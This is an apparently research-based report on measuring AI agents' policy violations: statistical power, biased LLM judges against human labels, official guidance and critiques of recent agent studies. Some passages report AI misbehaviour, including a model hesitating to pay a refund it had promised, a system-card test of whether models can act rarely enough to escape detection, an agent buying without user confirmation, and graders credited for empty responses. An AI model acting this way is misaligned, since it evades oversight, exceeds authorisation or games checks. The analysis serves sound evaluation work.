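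To test the checks, Chen introduced seven types of fault into graders. The checks caught every type, and 54 of 57 individual cases, with no false alarms on the repaired grader. They did not transfer to a second, independently written benchmark because its software lacked the functions they need. They also cannot show that the reference solution is right. Even so, a team can run a do-nothing agent through almost any benchmark in a few minutes to check that it fails tasks that require an action, such as a refund.

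### More runs with a biased grader

The original success rate in Chen's study was 94.3% over 4,320 runs. The 95% interval, assuming independent runs, was 93.6% to 95.0%. The correct figure was nearly 29 points below that interval, which allowed for chance but not for a fault that affected every run.

The expected squared error of an estimate is the square of its bias plus its variance, and extra runs reduce only the variance. When the shop's judge inflates a true violation rate of 1% to 5.85%, the 95% interval is 4.4% to 7.3% with 1,000 conversations and 5.7% to 6.0% with 100,000. The second interval looks much more convincing because it is narrower, but both exclude the true rate. Once the bias exceeds the standard error, the shop learns more from labelling some trajectories than from generating others.

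A biased judge can still be used to compare two agents if its error rates are the same on both, but the comparison needs more data. Suppose a safeguard reduces violations from 10% to 5%. With the same judge, the apparent rates are 13.5% and 9.25%, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 4.25 and the false alarms add noise. Detecting the improvement with 80% power takes about 870 tasks for each version, instead of about 430 with perfect labels.

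If the judge makes different errors on the two versions, running more tasks will not correct the comparison. For instance, the safeguard might make the agent state that it has verified the customer. If that wording makes the judge less likely to flag a violation, flags will fall even when the agent's behaviour has not improved. The shop therefore needs human labels from both versions.

### Whether people are a better standard

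Some of the evidence supports the objection that people are no more reliable than the automated judges they are supposed to check. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, the judge agreed with individual annotators 78.1% of the time, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other (80.0%). In the phone study, the best judge matched the final human labels on 90.9% of runs, while pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4%.

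Errors in the human labels also distort the judge's measured error rates, especially when violations are rare. Suppose 10,000 conversations contain 100 violations, and people label all 100 correctly but also mark 50 clean conversations (0.5% of the total) as violations. The judge flags 90 of the real violations and two or three of the 50 mislabelled conversations. Its measured sensitivity is about 62%, although its true sensitivity is 90%, so a team that relied on the labels of one hurried reader could reject a good judge.

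The objection is strong against a single unchecked label, but weaker against labels that two people assigned independently, supported with evidence and settled where they differed. Annotators in the phone study discussed their disagreements before fixing the final labels, so the 88.4% describes their initial labels, not the final ones used to assess the judges.

Another weakness of replacing people with a panel of judges is that the judges can agree because they share an error. Kim and colleagues found that models often make the same mistakes. The four judges in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* mostly agreed with one another on more than 85% of runs, which Jia and colleagues take as a sign of reliability. But a second judge with the same blind spot as the one in Im's study would also have passed all 11 forbidden database changes.

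People share blind spots too, and an automated judge may flag violations that two tired readers both missed. A program is more reliable than a person at checking the order of tool calls or counting days. The shop can use both the judge and the program as extra checks, then have a person re-examine every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements.

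## What official guidance and law ask for

Official documents give few numbers for how many conversations to test or how closely a judge must agree with people. US, European and international guidance mostly describes the qualities of a good evaluation and leaves the evaluator to decide how much evidence is enough. The EU's AI Act does impose binding testing duties, but those for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

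### NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations

In January 2026 NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. They cover only automated benchmarks, but apply to agents as well as language models. NIST wrote them mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or evaluate AI. It took comments until the end of March and appears not to have published a final version by early December.

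Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that NIST's draft advises evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims beyond what the benchmark covers. The draft doesn't fix the number of runs per task, which evaluators choose by weighing cost against uncertainty. Neither Smith's summary nor the published comments on the draft mention a minimum number of tasks.

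In its comment, the Princeton University group behind the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement of every evaluation protocol, rather than optional. The group uses five runs per task in its own work but does not propose five as a minimum.

Whether such a requirement would help depends on the claim. If the claim is a limit on the violation rate, an evaluator with 500 runs learns more from running 500 tasks once than from running 100 tasks five times. As a compromise, it could run 250 tasks once and another 50 five times. Those 300 different tasks are just enough to support a 1% limit if the agent commits no violations, and the repeated tasks give a rough idea of the agent's consistency. Requiring evaluators to repeat some tasks would be easier to defend than requiring them to repeat all of them.

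The Princeton researchers also want NIST to treat the release of trajectories as a prerequisite for judging whether an agent is safe and compliant. The draft lists release only as an emerging practice. Publishing trajectories lets outsiders label violations, even when the evaluator relied on an automated grader. Publishing the refund agent's trajectories would pose little privacy risk because the customers in its tests are simulated.

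Civil society groups also asked NIST for human review. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), signed with 17 other organisations, describes a trial that applied the draft guidance to language models recommending homes to buyers. People who audited the raw data found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. The Alliance also warns that a provider may withdraw the judge model, which would break the evaluation. A replacement judge will have its own error rates, so a company using the evaluation would need new human labels before it could compare this year's violation rate with last year's.

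### NIST's other work on agents

NIST's AI centre, which wrote the draft as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. An executive order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, so the new term does not refer to a more powerful kind of system.

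The centre launched an agent standards initiative in February 2026. NIST's launch statement, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. The initiative places no testing duties on anyone. The identity research could eventually help annotators label violations, because they often need to know who authorised an action.

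*Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems*, a NIST presentation from April, describes another NIST project, which checks agents while they work. Its example is a research agent whose reports cite sources. A language model judge checks whether each cited passage supports the agent's claim, whether the agent has kept the source's degree of certainty, and whether the passage is enough to support the whole claim. A similar probe could check each refund against the policy before payment. But a judge with a specificity of 95% would delay one legitimate refund in twenty, so the shop would first have to measure the judge's error rates against human labels.

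NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2) is an August 2026 draft with a wider scope than AI 800-2. Comments closed on 6 October. The framework gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments of AI systems, including agents. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) An organisation decides what it wants to know, then chooses test events and tools that produce data on it. The method is optional and meant to be customised, and the announcement gives no minimum number of tasks, runs or human labels. The framework could help the shop decide to measure skipped identity checks as well as wrong refunds, but the shop would still have to work out how large the test should be.

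CAISSI's newest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Whether an agent obeys its rules is a separate question.

### The International Network's best practices

The fullest official advice on checking automated graders is the *Best Practice* on automated evaluation of language models, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The document is meant for third-party evaluators and has no legal force. It builds on AI 800-2. NIST (2026) reports that members had reached a preliminary consensus at a meeting NIST's AI centre hosted in San Diego in December 2025.

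The Network asks evaluators to validate both automated scoring and language models that scan trajectories for cheating against human judgements on a representative sample. It suggests that they also consider using several judges, calculating how often the judges agree, and applying prediction-powered inference. It does not set a sample size or a minimum level of agreement.

A representative sample works well for validating a judge on common failures, but it contains too few rare violations to measure the judge's sensitivity to them. To measure that, the shop would still have to sample flagged and other high-risk conversations more heavily.

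The Network recommends several runs per task and, where possible, a power analysis to choose the number of tasks. It tells evaluators to balance both against cost and to report standard errors or intervals with the results. Its glossary also describes preregistration as best practice. Preregistration means agreeing on the experiments and drafting the reports before starting to set up the model for testing.

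The numbers in the document concern how to divide up a benchmark. Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to get the best performance from a model. If they do this on the tasks used for the final score, the score will be too high. The Network therefore suggests setting aside 2 to 5 tasks for exploration, using 70 to 80% for tuning, and keeping 20 to 30% for the final evaluation.

This split makes the final evaluation less precise when the benchmark is small. Only 40 to 60 of the shop's 200 tasks would remain for it. At a violation rate of 20%, the standard error would rise from 2.8 points to between 5.2 and 6.3. If the agent committed no violations in the final evaluation, the upper bound on its violation rate would be between 4.9% and 7.2%. The Network adds that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of each set matters more. A shop with a 1% limit should therefore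 reserve its 300 or more evaluation tasks first and tune the agent on any additional tasks.

The shop's main question is outside the document's scope. The Network excludes evaluations of agents and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as a violation rate does. It does say that many of its practices apply to agent evaluations. The document also leaves out the interpretation of results, so it gives no advice on whether a measured rate is low enough for release.

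### Testing duties in the AI Act

The AI Act places its testing duties for high-risk systems on providers, including companies that put a system into service under their own name. High-risk systems include those used for decisions in certain areas, such as hiring and credit scoring, and those used as safety components of some regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but the shop's refund agent would not.

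Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market or into service. The tests must use metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

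Defining a threshold in advance prevents the provider from choosing one to fit the results. But the Act lets the provider choose the number and does not specify how confident the provider must be that the system meets it. Suppose the provider of a hiring agent sets a limit of 1% for applications rejected on a forbidden ground, tests 100 applications and finds no such case. The measured rate is within the limit, but the upper bound on the true rate is 2.95%. The two articles do not make clear whether this result is enough. Harmonised European standards could settle such details, since under the Act a provider who follows them is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover.

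The Act also does not prescribe a benchmark. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) argues that rules of this kind still make benchmark validity more important, because a score used to show compliance has to reflect the property it is meant to measure.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for regulated products. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

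### The EU's code for general-purpose models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which already apply. Article 55 requires them to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing, to find and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and so is covered, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but it doesn't specify how much testing the developer must do.

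The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives these developers one way to meet their obligations. The Commission says the chapter is relevant to only a small number of companies. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting call the Code a voluntary tool. A developer that declines to sign it still has to evaluate its models.

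Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the results are correct for the test itself, so a faulty grader or a sample that is too small undermines it. External validity means the results hold outside the test, which depends on how closely the tasks resemble real use. An evaluation is reproducible if someone else can repeat it and get consistent results.

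An evaluation can have one of these qualities without the others. Chen's faulty grading program, for example, would produce the same inflated success rate every time anyone ran it. None of the three requires a fixed number of tasks or runs, so developers have to argue that their evidence is sufficient. METR (2025), a nonprofit evaluator, outlines a safety framework based on the Code in which developers also test for unexpected behaviour and leave a margin of safety.

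The Code applies to models, not to each product that other companies build with them. A developer's evaluation of how much a model helps someone plan a cyberattack will not show whether the shop's refund agent checks a customer's identity. The shop needs its own test because its agent has a different scaffold, different tools and its own policy.

### A Chinese standard with numbers

China's official bodies have set numerical standards for chatbots. The country's Interim Measures for generative AI services regulate content safety, and in 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published technical requirements to support them. When people check a service's replies, they must draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a test bank, and at least 90% of the replies must be acceptable.

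With a sample of 1,000, this rule can distinguish fairly well between services with similar true rates. A service with a true rate of 88% would pass about 3% of the time, and one with a true rate of 92% would pass about 99% of the time. The people who check the replies also provide the human labels that much other guidance leaves to the evaluator.

A numerical limit is useful only if it suits the risk. A refund agent that handled 10,000 conversations a day and broke the policy in 10% of them would commit 1,000 violations a day. The Chinese requirements cover what a chatbot writes, not what an agent does. A comparable rule for agents would need different limits for an improper refund and a deleted database.

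### Standards from researchers

For agents, the International Network refers evaluators to AI 800-2, the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, and two other voluntary documents. METR's *Example Protocol for AI Agent Evaluations* is a worked example of how to test whether an agent has dangerous autonomous abilities. The main risk it addresses is underestimating those abilities. In its related guidance on elicitation, METR therefore asks people to examine failed runs and separate real failures from those with an easily fixed cause, such as a broken tool.

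A deployer also has to look for errors that make the violation rate look too low. If the refund agent's payment tool is broken during the test, for example, the agent cannot pay the wrong person. The shop should therefore read some of the runs without violations to confirm that the agent had a chance to break the rules.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) gives benchmark builders a checklist. It covers whether a task can be solved only by an agent with the ability being tested, whether the grader's verdict is correct, and whether the builders report the benchmark's limitations. In one example, an agent that returned empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks. It got credit on tasks where the right outcome is to change nothing.

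In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues say that builders who use a language model as judge should provide evidence that it is accurate, consistent and in agreement with people. Builders should also report statistical significance, for instance with confidence intervals. Like the Network, Zhu and colleagues don't specify how much agreement is required. The checklist is for public benchmarks, but a company could apply most of it to its own tests in a day or two.

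None of these documents helps much with general claims. The EU duties concern a particular model or system, so they give a provider no legal reason to test a second one. The Network mentions compatibility with a range of AI systems only as a practical factor in choosing a benchmark. A vendor could test a safeguard on a single model and sell it "for AI agents" without conflicting with any of these documents, except perhaps NIST's advice against overgeneralising.

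| Document | Force | Tasks and runs | Several models | Human validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Voluntary | Weigh runs against cost; report uncertainty | Keep claims within what was tested | Release of trajectories is an emerging practice |
| NIST AI 200-2 (draft) | Voluntary | Organisation designs its own test | Organisation decides | Organisation decides |
| International Network | Voluntary; excludes agents | Several runs; power analysis where possible | Not required | Representative sample, no set size |
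| AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider sets thresholds in advance | Only the system itself | Not specified |
| EU Code, Appendix 3 | Voluntary route to meeting a binding duty | Internal validity and reproducibility | Only the developer's model | Implied by internal validity |
| TC260 requirements (chatbots) | Support binding Chinese rules | 1,000 questions, at least 90% acceptable | Only the service itself | People check the sample |
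| METR's example protocol | Voluntary | An example to adapt | One agent at a time | People examine failed runs |
| Zhu and colleagues' checklist | Voluntary | Report statistical significance | Not required | Evidence that the judge agrees with people |

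## How current agent evaluations measure up

Official guidance leaves most numerical standards to evaluators, and most published language model benchmarks do not report uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

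That figure is approximate because the 29 expert reviewers did not always agree. They coded 46 of the papers twice, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, which on a yes-or-no question means agreeing about 76% of the time. Adding intervals to the remaining papers also wouldn't be enough to support claims about new tasks, because an interval for generalised accuracy assumes that the tasks are a random sample. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew even some of their tasks at random.

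The review covers language-model benchmarks of all kinds, not just tests of agents. There appears to be no published audit of how often papers on agents report repeated runs or confidence intervals. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) comes closest. It scores papers on what they disclose under five headings: the benchmark's identity, the scaffold, the model's settings, the cost, and the breakdown of failures. Eight well-known agent benchmark papers averaged 0.38 out of 1, and four older papers on question-answering and similar tests averaged 0.66.

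Two of the gaps are directly relevant to statistical power. None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models, so another team can't use them to budget for enough runs. None fully identified the software image in which the agents ran either, so a second team that gets a different score can't tell whether the cause is chance or a change in the environment. The five headings don't cover repeated runs or intervals, and eight papers are too few to describe a whole field.

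*FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extract facts about fruit flies from scientific papers, includes a short survey of how other agent benchmarks report uncertainty. It lists SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld as influential benchmarks whose papers gave single scores without formal intervals or significance tests. It cites τ-bench as a better example for its use of pass^k, along with BrowserGym, a large evaluation of web agents that reported uncertainty and documented what it had left out for lack of budget.

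Later researchers can use a benchmark differently from the paper that introduced it. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified, and Rabanser and colleagues ran theirs five times on GAIA. But deployers often see only a headline score, and the original papers for these five benchmarks did not report the uncertainty in theirs.

### What developers disclose about their agents

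Developers publish even less about the safety of finished products. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 items of information on each of 30 widely used agents available by the end of 2025. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. They could document outside testing only for Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex.

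Developers of the most capable models usually publish a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks. Most cover only the model and leave out the agent built on it, including its scaffold. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific cards for only four products: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the AI Agent Index website, these were also the only four of the 13 most autonomous agents whose developers disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

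The ChatGPT Agent system card covers OpenAI's usage policies, jailbreaks, hallucinations, fairness, dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, and autonomy. These are sensible subjects for a developer to test, but they don't include the rules of the business deploying the agent, such as a shop's refund policy.

A company may also have run tests that it did not publish, though a deployer can't give weight to results it can't see. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence, and gave companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index also stops at the end of 2025, so some of these developers may have published more since.

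The gaps are largest for platforms on which businesses build their own agents. Across the 13 enterprise platforms, two thirds of the safety items had no public information, compared with 44% for chat products. HubSpot, which sells one of these platforms, had an outside firm test its security, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. They point out that the platform's owner can't foresee every use, while the business that sets up the agent can't inspect the underlying model. If the shop builds its refund agent this way, it may be the only party able to test the finished agent.

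Nearly all the agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which is encouraging for testers. A vendor that tested a safeguard on several models from each of these three families would cover most of the products. It would have good evidence about those families, and although this would not support a claim about agents in general, it may be all its customers need.

### Four recent evaluations

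Research papers usually give enough detail to compare their methods with the standards. The four 2026 papers in the table below are examples, not a representative sample.

Two of the evaluations test whether models follow rules about what they may do. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) gave two models the records of 200 real security incidents at a financial institution and had them draft response plans. Some actions, such as restoring a computer, needed approval. None of the proposed actions were carried out. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested small models that run on a user's device and decide whether to carry out requests such as deleting a file or approving a refund.

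In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained guards, which are models that check another agent's tool calls against a policy and can block them. The remaining study, *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), measured task success. Its agents had to configure software so that it would build, start and keep running.

| Study | Tasks | Runs | Models | Source of violation labels | Intervals |
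|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbieri and colleagues | 200 incidents | One per model and prompt, plus three reruns of the whole set | 2 | Program that checks the proposed plan | Yes, for the choice of incidents |
| Shang, Du and colleagues | 1,374 test episodes | One training run per method | 2 trained guards | Language model and program; one person checked every test label | Yes, but not for variation between training runs |
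| Ding and colleagues | 136 | One per model | 7 | None; programs check task success | Yes, for the choice of tasks |
| Tian and colleagues | 24 or 48 clusters of cases | 192 or 1,536 per condition | 13 | Program that reads the tool call | Yes, allowing for clusters |

### One run per task

Ding and colleagues tested seven models on 136 tasks. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, solving 75.0% of them (95% interval 67.1% to 81.5%), and Claude Sonnet 5 came second with 72.8%. The researchers tested this difference using the 14 families of related tasks as the independent units and got a p-value of 0.59, so they do not claim that Gemini 3.6 Flash is better than Claude Sonnet 5.

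Each model attempted each task once. This is a reasonable use of a fixed budget for a claim about new tasks, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals do not cover variation between runs. The larger problem is that 136 tasks are too few to separate the top five models, which are within 9 points of one another. If two models disagreed on a fifth of the tasks, the minimum detectable effect at 80% power would be about 10 points, even before allowing for the families.

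Barbieri and colleagues also ran each model once on each incident under each prompt, but repeated the whole experiment three times. The share of plans that their program had to change because they contained a violation stayed between 54.9% and 56.1%. This is good evidence that the overall rate is stable, but weaker evidence about individual incidents.

In their results, putting the policy in the prompt reduced GPT-5.2's violation rate from 54% to 47%. Both rates come from the same 200 incidents, and McNemar's test on the pairs gives p = 0.0056, so the improvement is probably real, though small. Comparing the separate 95% intervals could miss it, because they overlap (47.1% to 60.8% and 40.2% to 53.9%).

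A study of a training method has another source of variation, because training the same model again can produce a different guard. Shang, Du and colleagues trained one guard against a fixed collection of attack strategies and another against a collection that grew during training. On 535 test episodes that each contained a violation, the first guard missed 58 and the second missed 44. The second caught 15 violations that the first had missed, and missed one that the first had caught.

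The 95% interval for that improvement runs from 1.2 to 4.2 percentage points, even allowing for related episodes. So there is little doubt that the second guard did better than the first on cases like these under the researchers' blocking rule. There is much more doubt about whether enlarging the collection makes better guards, since the researchers trained only one guard each way.

The improvement also depends on how the deployer uses the guard's output. The guards could flag a call for verification without blocking it, and the first guard had already flagged 13 of the 15 extra violations the second one caught. When the researchers counted every flag as a block, the first guard missed one fewer violation than the second. A deployer who has a person examine every flagged call would therefore gain nothing from the new method.

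### Thirteen models and two

The same change to a prompt can help one model and harm another. In the incident study, adding the policy slightly improved GPT-5.2's results but raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's violation rate from 36% to 87%. A team that had tested only GPT-5.2 might have recommended the policy text to everyone. Barbieri and colleagues tested two models, which is enough to show that the effect differs between models but not which response is more common.

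In tests by Shang, Du and colleagues, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 followed a policy much more often when it had seen the text. In scenarios similar to the training data, it broke the policy in 98.5% of the episodes designed to provoke a violation when it had not seen the policy, and in 14.8% when it had. The incident study's result therefore does not show that Claude models in general respond badly to written policies. The two studies used different tasks, and the prompt in the incident study already marked which actions needed approval, so the policy text there added less information. These differences make it hard to predict how a written policy will affect a new agent without testing it.

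Tian and colleagues come much closer to supporting a general claim. They tested whether making a correct decision can lead an agent to make a wrong one later in the same session. In one task, the agent works through ten requests to delete files. The seventh file is under a legal hold, so deleting it is a violation. In the test condition, the third file was under a similar hold that the legal department has lifted, so deleting it is correct. In the control condition, the third file is an ordinary one.

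All 13 models broke the rule more often in the test condition than in the control condition. Nemotron 3.5, the most affected, broke it in 813 of 1,536 test runs, compared with 84 control runs. In another task, the agent saw one large refund with a manager's approval and later another without it. A shop that tested each refund in a separate session would miss this failure, because it depends on what the agent has just done.

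The researchers fixed the design and analysis of each main test in a time-stamped record before collecting its data. This stops them from changing the analysis after seeing the results. However, their main table gives each model's result at whichever sampling setting produced the largest increase, and picking the largest of several noisy results tends to overstate the true effect.

At the one setting common to all 13 models, violations rose in ten and stayed at zero in two. Tian and colleagues ran only the control condition on the other model. Under the sign test, ten increases out of ten changes give a p-value of 0.002. Models from the same developer may share faults, but counting each developer once still leaves seven increases out of seven, with a p-value of 0.016. The claim therefore holds under a stricter analysis, at least for small open-weight models. The researchers did not test the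 large commercial models that most deployed agents use, and they switched off the models' reasoning in the main experiments. On τ²-bench, they found the effect with reasoning on in all four models they tested.

These results also show that a model with no violations in one condition can still break the rule in another. Google's Gemma 4 E4B had no violations in 1,536 control runs but broke the rule in 58 of 1,536 runs (3.8%) in the test condition. If the control runs had been independent, the upper bound on the violation rate in that condition would be 0.2%. But they came from 48 clusters of related cases, and 48 independent trials with no violations would give an upper bound of about 6%.

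### Programs instead of people

The four studies relied mainly on programs to identify violations, and none had people read complete trajectories and decide from scratch whether a violation had occurred. Wu and Gong show that such human review is possible on a modest scale, since people reviewed all 600 trajectories in their experiment. How much the reliance on programs matters depends on what counts as a violation.

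In the experiment by Tian and colleagues, a violation is a call to the delete or approve tool on a restricted item. A program can find such a call as reliably as a person. The labels marking items as restricted are less certain, and two language models checked them instead of people. One of these models, Qwen3.8-27B, was also among the 13 tested, so if it misread an item, the error could have affected both the labels and the results. The risk seems small, because the researchers generated the items to fit known rules and required both models to agree. People could have removed most of the remaining doubt by checking a sample.

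The incident study has a more serious labelling problem. Its program counts a proposed action as a violation if the action needs approval and the released data show none. Barbieri and colleagues acknowledge that the institution's private records might contain approvals missing from the released data. They also report that the human analysts' own plans contained no violations in 200 incidents, but the study took the approvals for those plans from its own mapping rules rather than from approval logs. This result is therefore poor evidence that the analysts always had permission, and the comparison with the models is less informative than it appears.

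The program applied four rules and found violations using only the two about approval. Restoring a computer without approval accounted for 431 of the 466 violations. An overall violation rate from this study therefore mostly reflects one kind of mistake, and it would be unwise to use it to judge how well a model follows security policies in general.

Shang, Du and colleagues came closest to human labelling. For each test episode, a language model proposed a label and a program checked the rule. One person then reviewed the label, and the researchers discarded any episode that failed. Afterwards, a reviewer labelled 100 of the remaining episodes without seeing their labels and agreed with 98 of them.

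That agreement is high partly because the hard cases had already been removed. The program's checks alone removed 27% of the candidate episodes in scenarios similar to the training data and 38% in less familiar ones. Real customers will bring hard cases, so a guard's error rate could be higher in use than on the cleaned test. The 100 labels also measure whether one reviewer agrees with the reference, not whether two people would independently reach the same verdict.

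The data that Shang, Du and colleagues prepared for training suggest that language models used as judges tend to miss violations, which would make an agent look safer than it is. A program found violations in 1,095 of the records it could decide, and the language model labelled 180 of these as compliant. The language model flagged only 11 of the 1,941 records that the program had passed. If the program was right each time, the language model missed about 16% of violations and raised false alarms on 0.6% of clean records. These are not firm error rates, because nobody has settled all the disagreements.

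Ding and colleagues checked their programs with unusual care. Every task must accept a correct reference solution and reject three kinds of submission that involve no real work, including one that changes nothing. They saw the need for these checks during a pilot, when they found that the early instructions repeated 58 of the 61 hidden values the grader looked for. A script could solve the pilot tasks by copying the instructions into the answer. They discarded the pilot scores and rewrote the instructions.

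The grader is well suited to measuring task success, but it checks only the end result. It collects the configuration files the agent submitted, deletes the environment the agent worked in and rebuilds the system from scratch. This prevents an agent from getting credit for a temporary fix, but it would not reveal a forbidden action that left no trace in those files.

### Which standards evaluators skip, and why

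All four studies report intervals, which makes them better than most of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, but three rely mainly on single runs or a single training run for each method. The studies differ most in model diversity, ranging from two models to 13. They meet the standard for human labelling least often.

Cost is one reason some evaluations do not repeat runs. *FlyAOC* notes that measuring consistency as τ-bench does requires running every task several times, so it uses the more affordable option of calculating intervals from runs already completed. Those intervals account for the choice of genes but not for variation between runs. *FlyAOC* therefore reports small gaps between agents only as patterns in the data and draws firmer conclusions only from large gaps. This is a sensible way to report an evaluation that a team cannot afford to repeat.

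But repeating runs can cost less than expected. Ding and colleagues stopped any run whose model charges reached a limit of $2 to $3. Running all seven models four more times on all 136 tasks would take 3,808 runs and cost at most about $7,600 to $11,400 in model charges. Computing and staff time would add to that, since each run can last up to 35 minutes. The extra runs would show how consistent each model is but reveal little about how the models would rank on new tasks.

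Cheaper models make larger experiments possible. Tian and colleagues tested 13 models, with several complete replications, on two local machines with consumer graphics cards, using a little over 1,300 hours of processor time. But a deployer who uses a large commercial model has to check separately whether the results apply to it.

People's time is harder to obtain. Ding and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 5 working alone with a junior engineer directing the same model. The engineer solved 23 of 25 tasks, and the model alone solved 18. With one engineer and 25 tasks, this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.125). The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the engineer's judgement from that of a better scaffold. A convincing comparison would need several engineers and many more hours of their work.

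Privacy can also restrict human review. Barbieri and colleagues studied incident records from a working security team, and the raw records could not leave the institution. The researchers used the analysts' existing records instead of asking new people to label the plans. Outside reviewers can rerun the program on anonymised data, but they cannot check whether a particular action was approved.

Barbieri and colleagues rejected a language-model judge partly because its verdicts could change between runs, which is another reason to use a program. People could still check for violations that the program's rules leave out by reading 100 trajectories that it passed. At ten minutes each, this would take about 17 hours, which is little work compared with building any of these benchmarks.

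## From test results to a deployment decision

A shop that sets a limit on violations, tests its agent and releases it if it passes is relying on four premises:

- Expected harm depends on how often and how badly the agent breaks its rules.
- Tests can estimate both.
- The estimate carries over to real customers.
- A limit fixed before the test leads to better decisions than judging each result as it comes in.

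Each premise faces a serious objection. The one about real customers is the weakest.

### Harm that breaks no rule

An agent can do harm without committing a violation if nobody wrote the relevant rule. *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year. The model then debated whether to pay the $3.50, reasoning that "every dollar counts". A policy that lists when an agent may pay refunds might not require it to pay the ones it has promised. An agent that refuses every refund never pays the wrong person, but it is useless and infuriates customers.

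The shop can fix most of these problems by setting a minimum success rate alongside the violation limit and adding a rule whenever readers find a harm that the policy did not anticipate. Severe violations need a separate limit because an average hides them. Some harms will still be unforeseen, and people who read whole trajectories are most likely to notice them.

### Violations too rare for the test

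As with the rare $20,000 mistake, a test can miss behaviour that appears in real use, simply because real use involves far more conversations.

A model trying to avoid detection could exploit this difference in scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test of whether models can do this. The testers told each model to take a harmless action, such as using a particular variable name, 1% of the time. When the prompt supplied a random string or a working procedure, Mythos 5.1 sometimes took the action, but less than 1% of the time. When it had to find its own source of randomness, it never took the action in 4,000 samples, and neither did any other model tested that way. Anthropic adds that a fixed-size test would be less likely to detect the behaviour if a model acted even more rarely than intended.

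So there is little sign yet that models can do this unaided. Ordinary rare errors are a more immediate problem for the shop, and it needs blocks such as the payment cap to deal with them.

### From test customers to real ones

Rabanser and colleagues list several agents that did well in internal assessments but failed in use. One was OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

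An agent's violation rate can change after testing even if the agent does not, because customers and tools change. Suppose the refund agent breaks the policy in 0.2% of ordinary conversations and 5% of conversations about orders paid for with two gift cards. If 5% of conversations are about such orders, the overall rate is 0.44%. If that share rises to 20% after Christmas, the overall rate rises to 1.16%.

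Some customers choose their words to make the agent fail. A trick that works one time in ten has a 96% chance of working at least once in 30 conversations, and a fraudster can open 30 conversations in an afternoon. An average failure rate across ordinary customers does not measure this risk. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than its Opus 5 model did, a weakness that a caller posing as the account holder would try to exploit.

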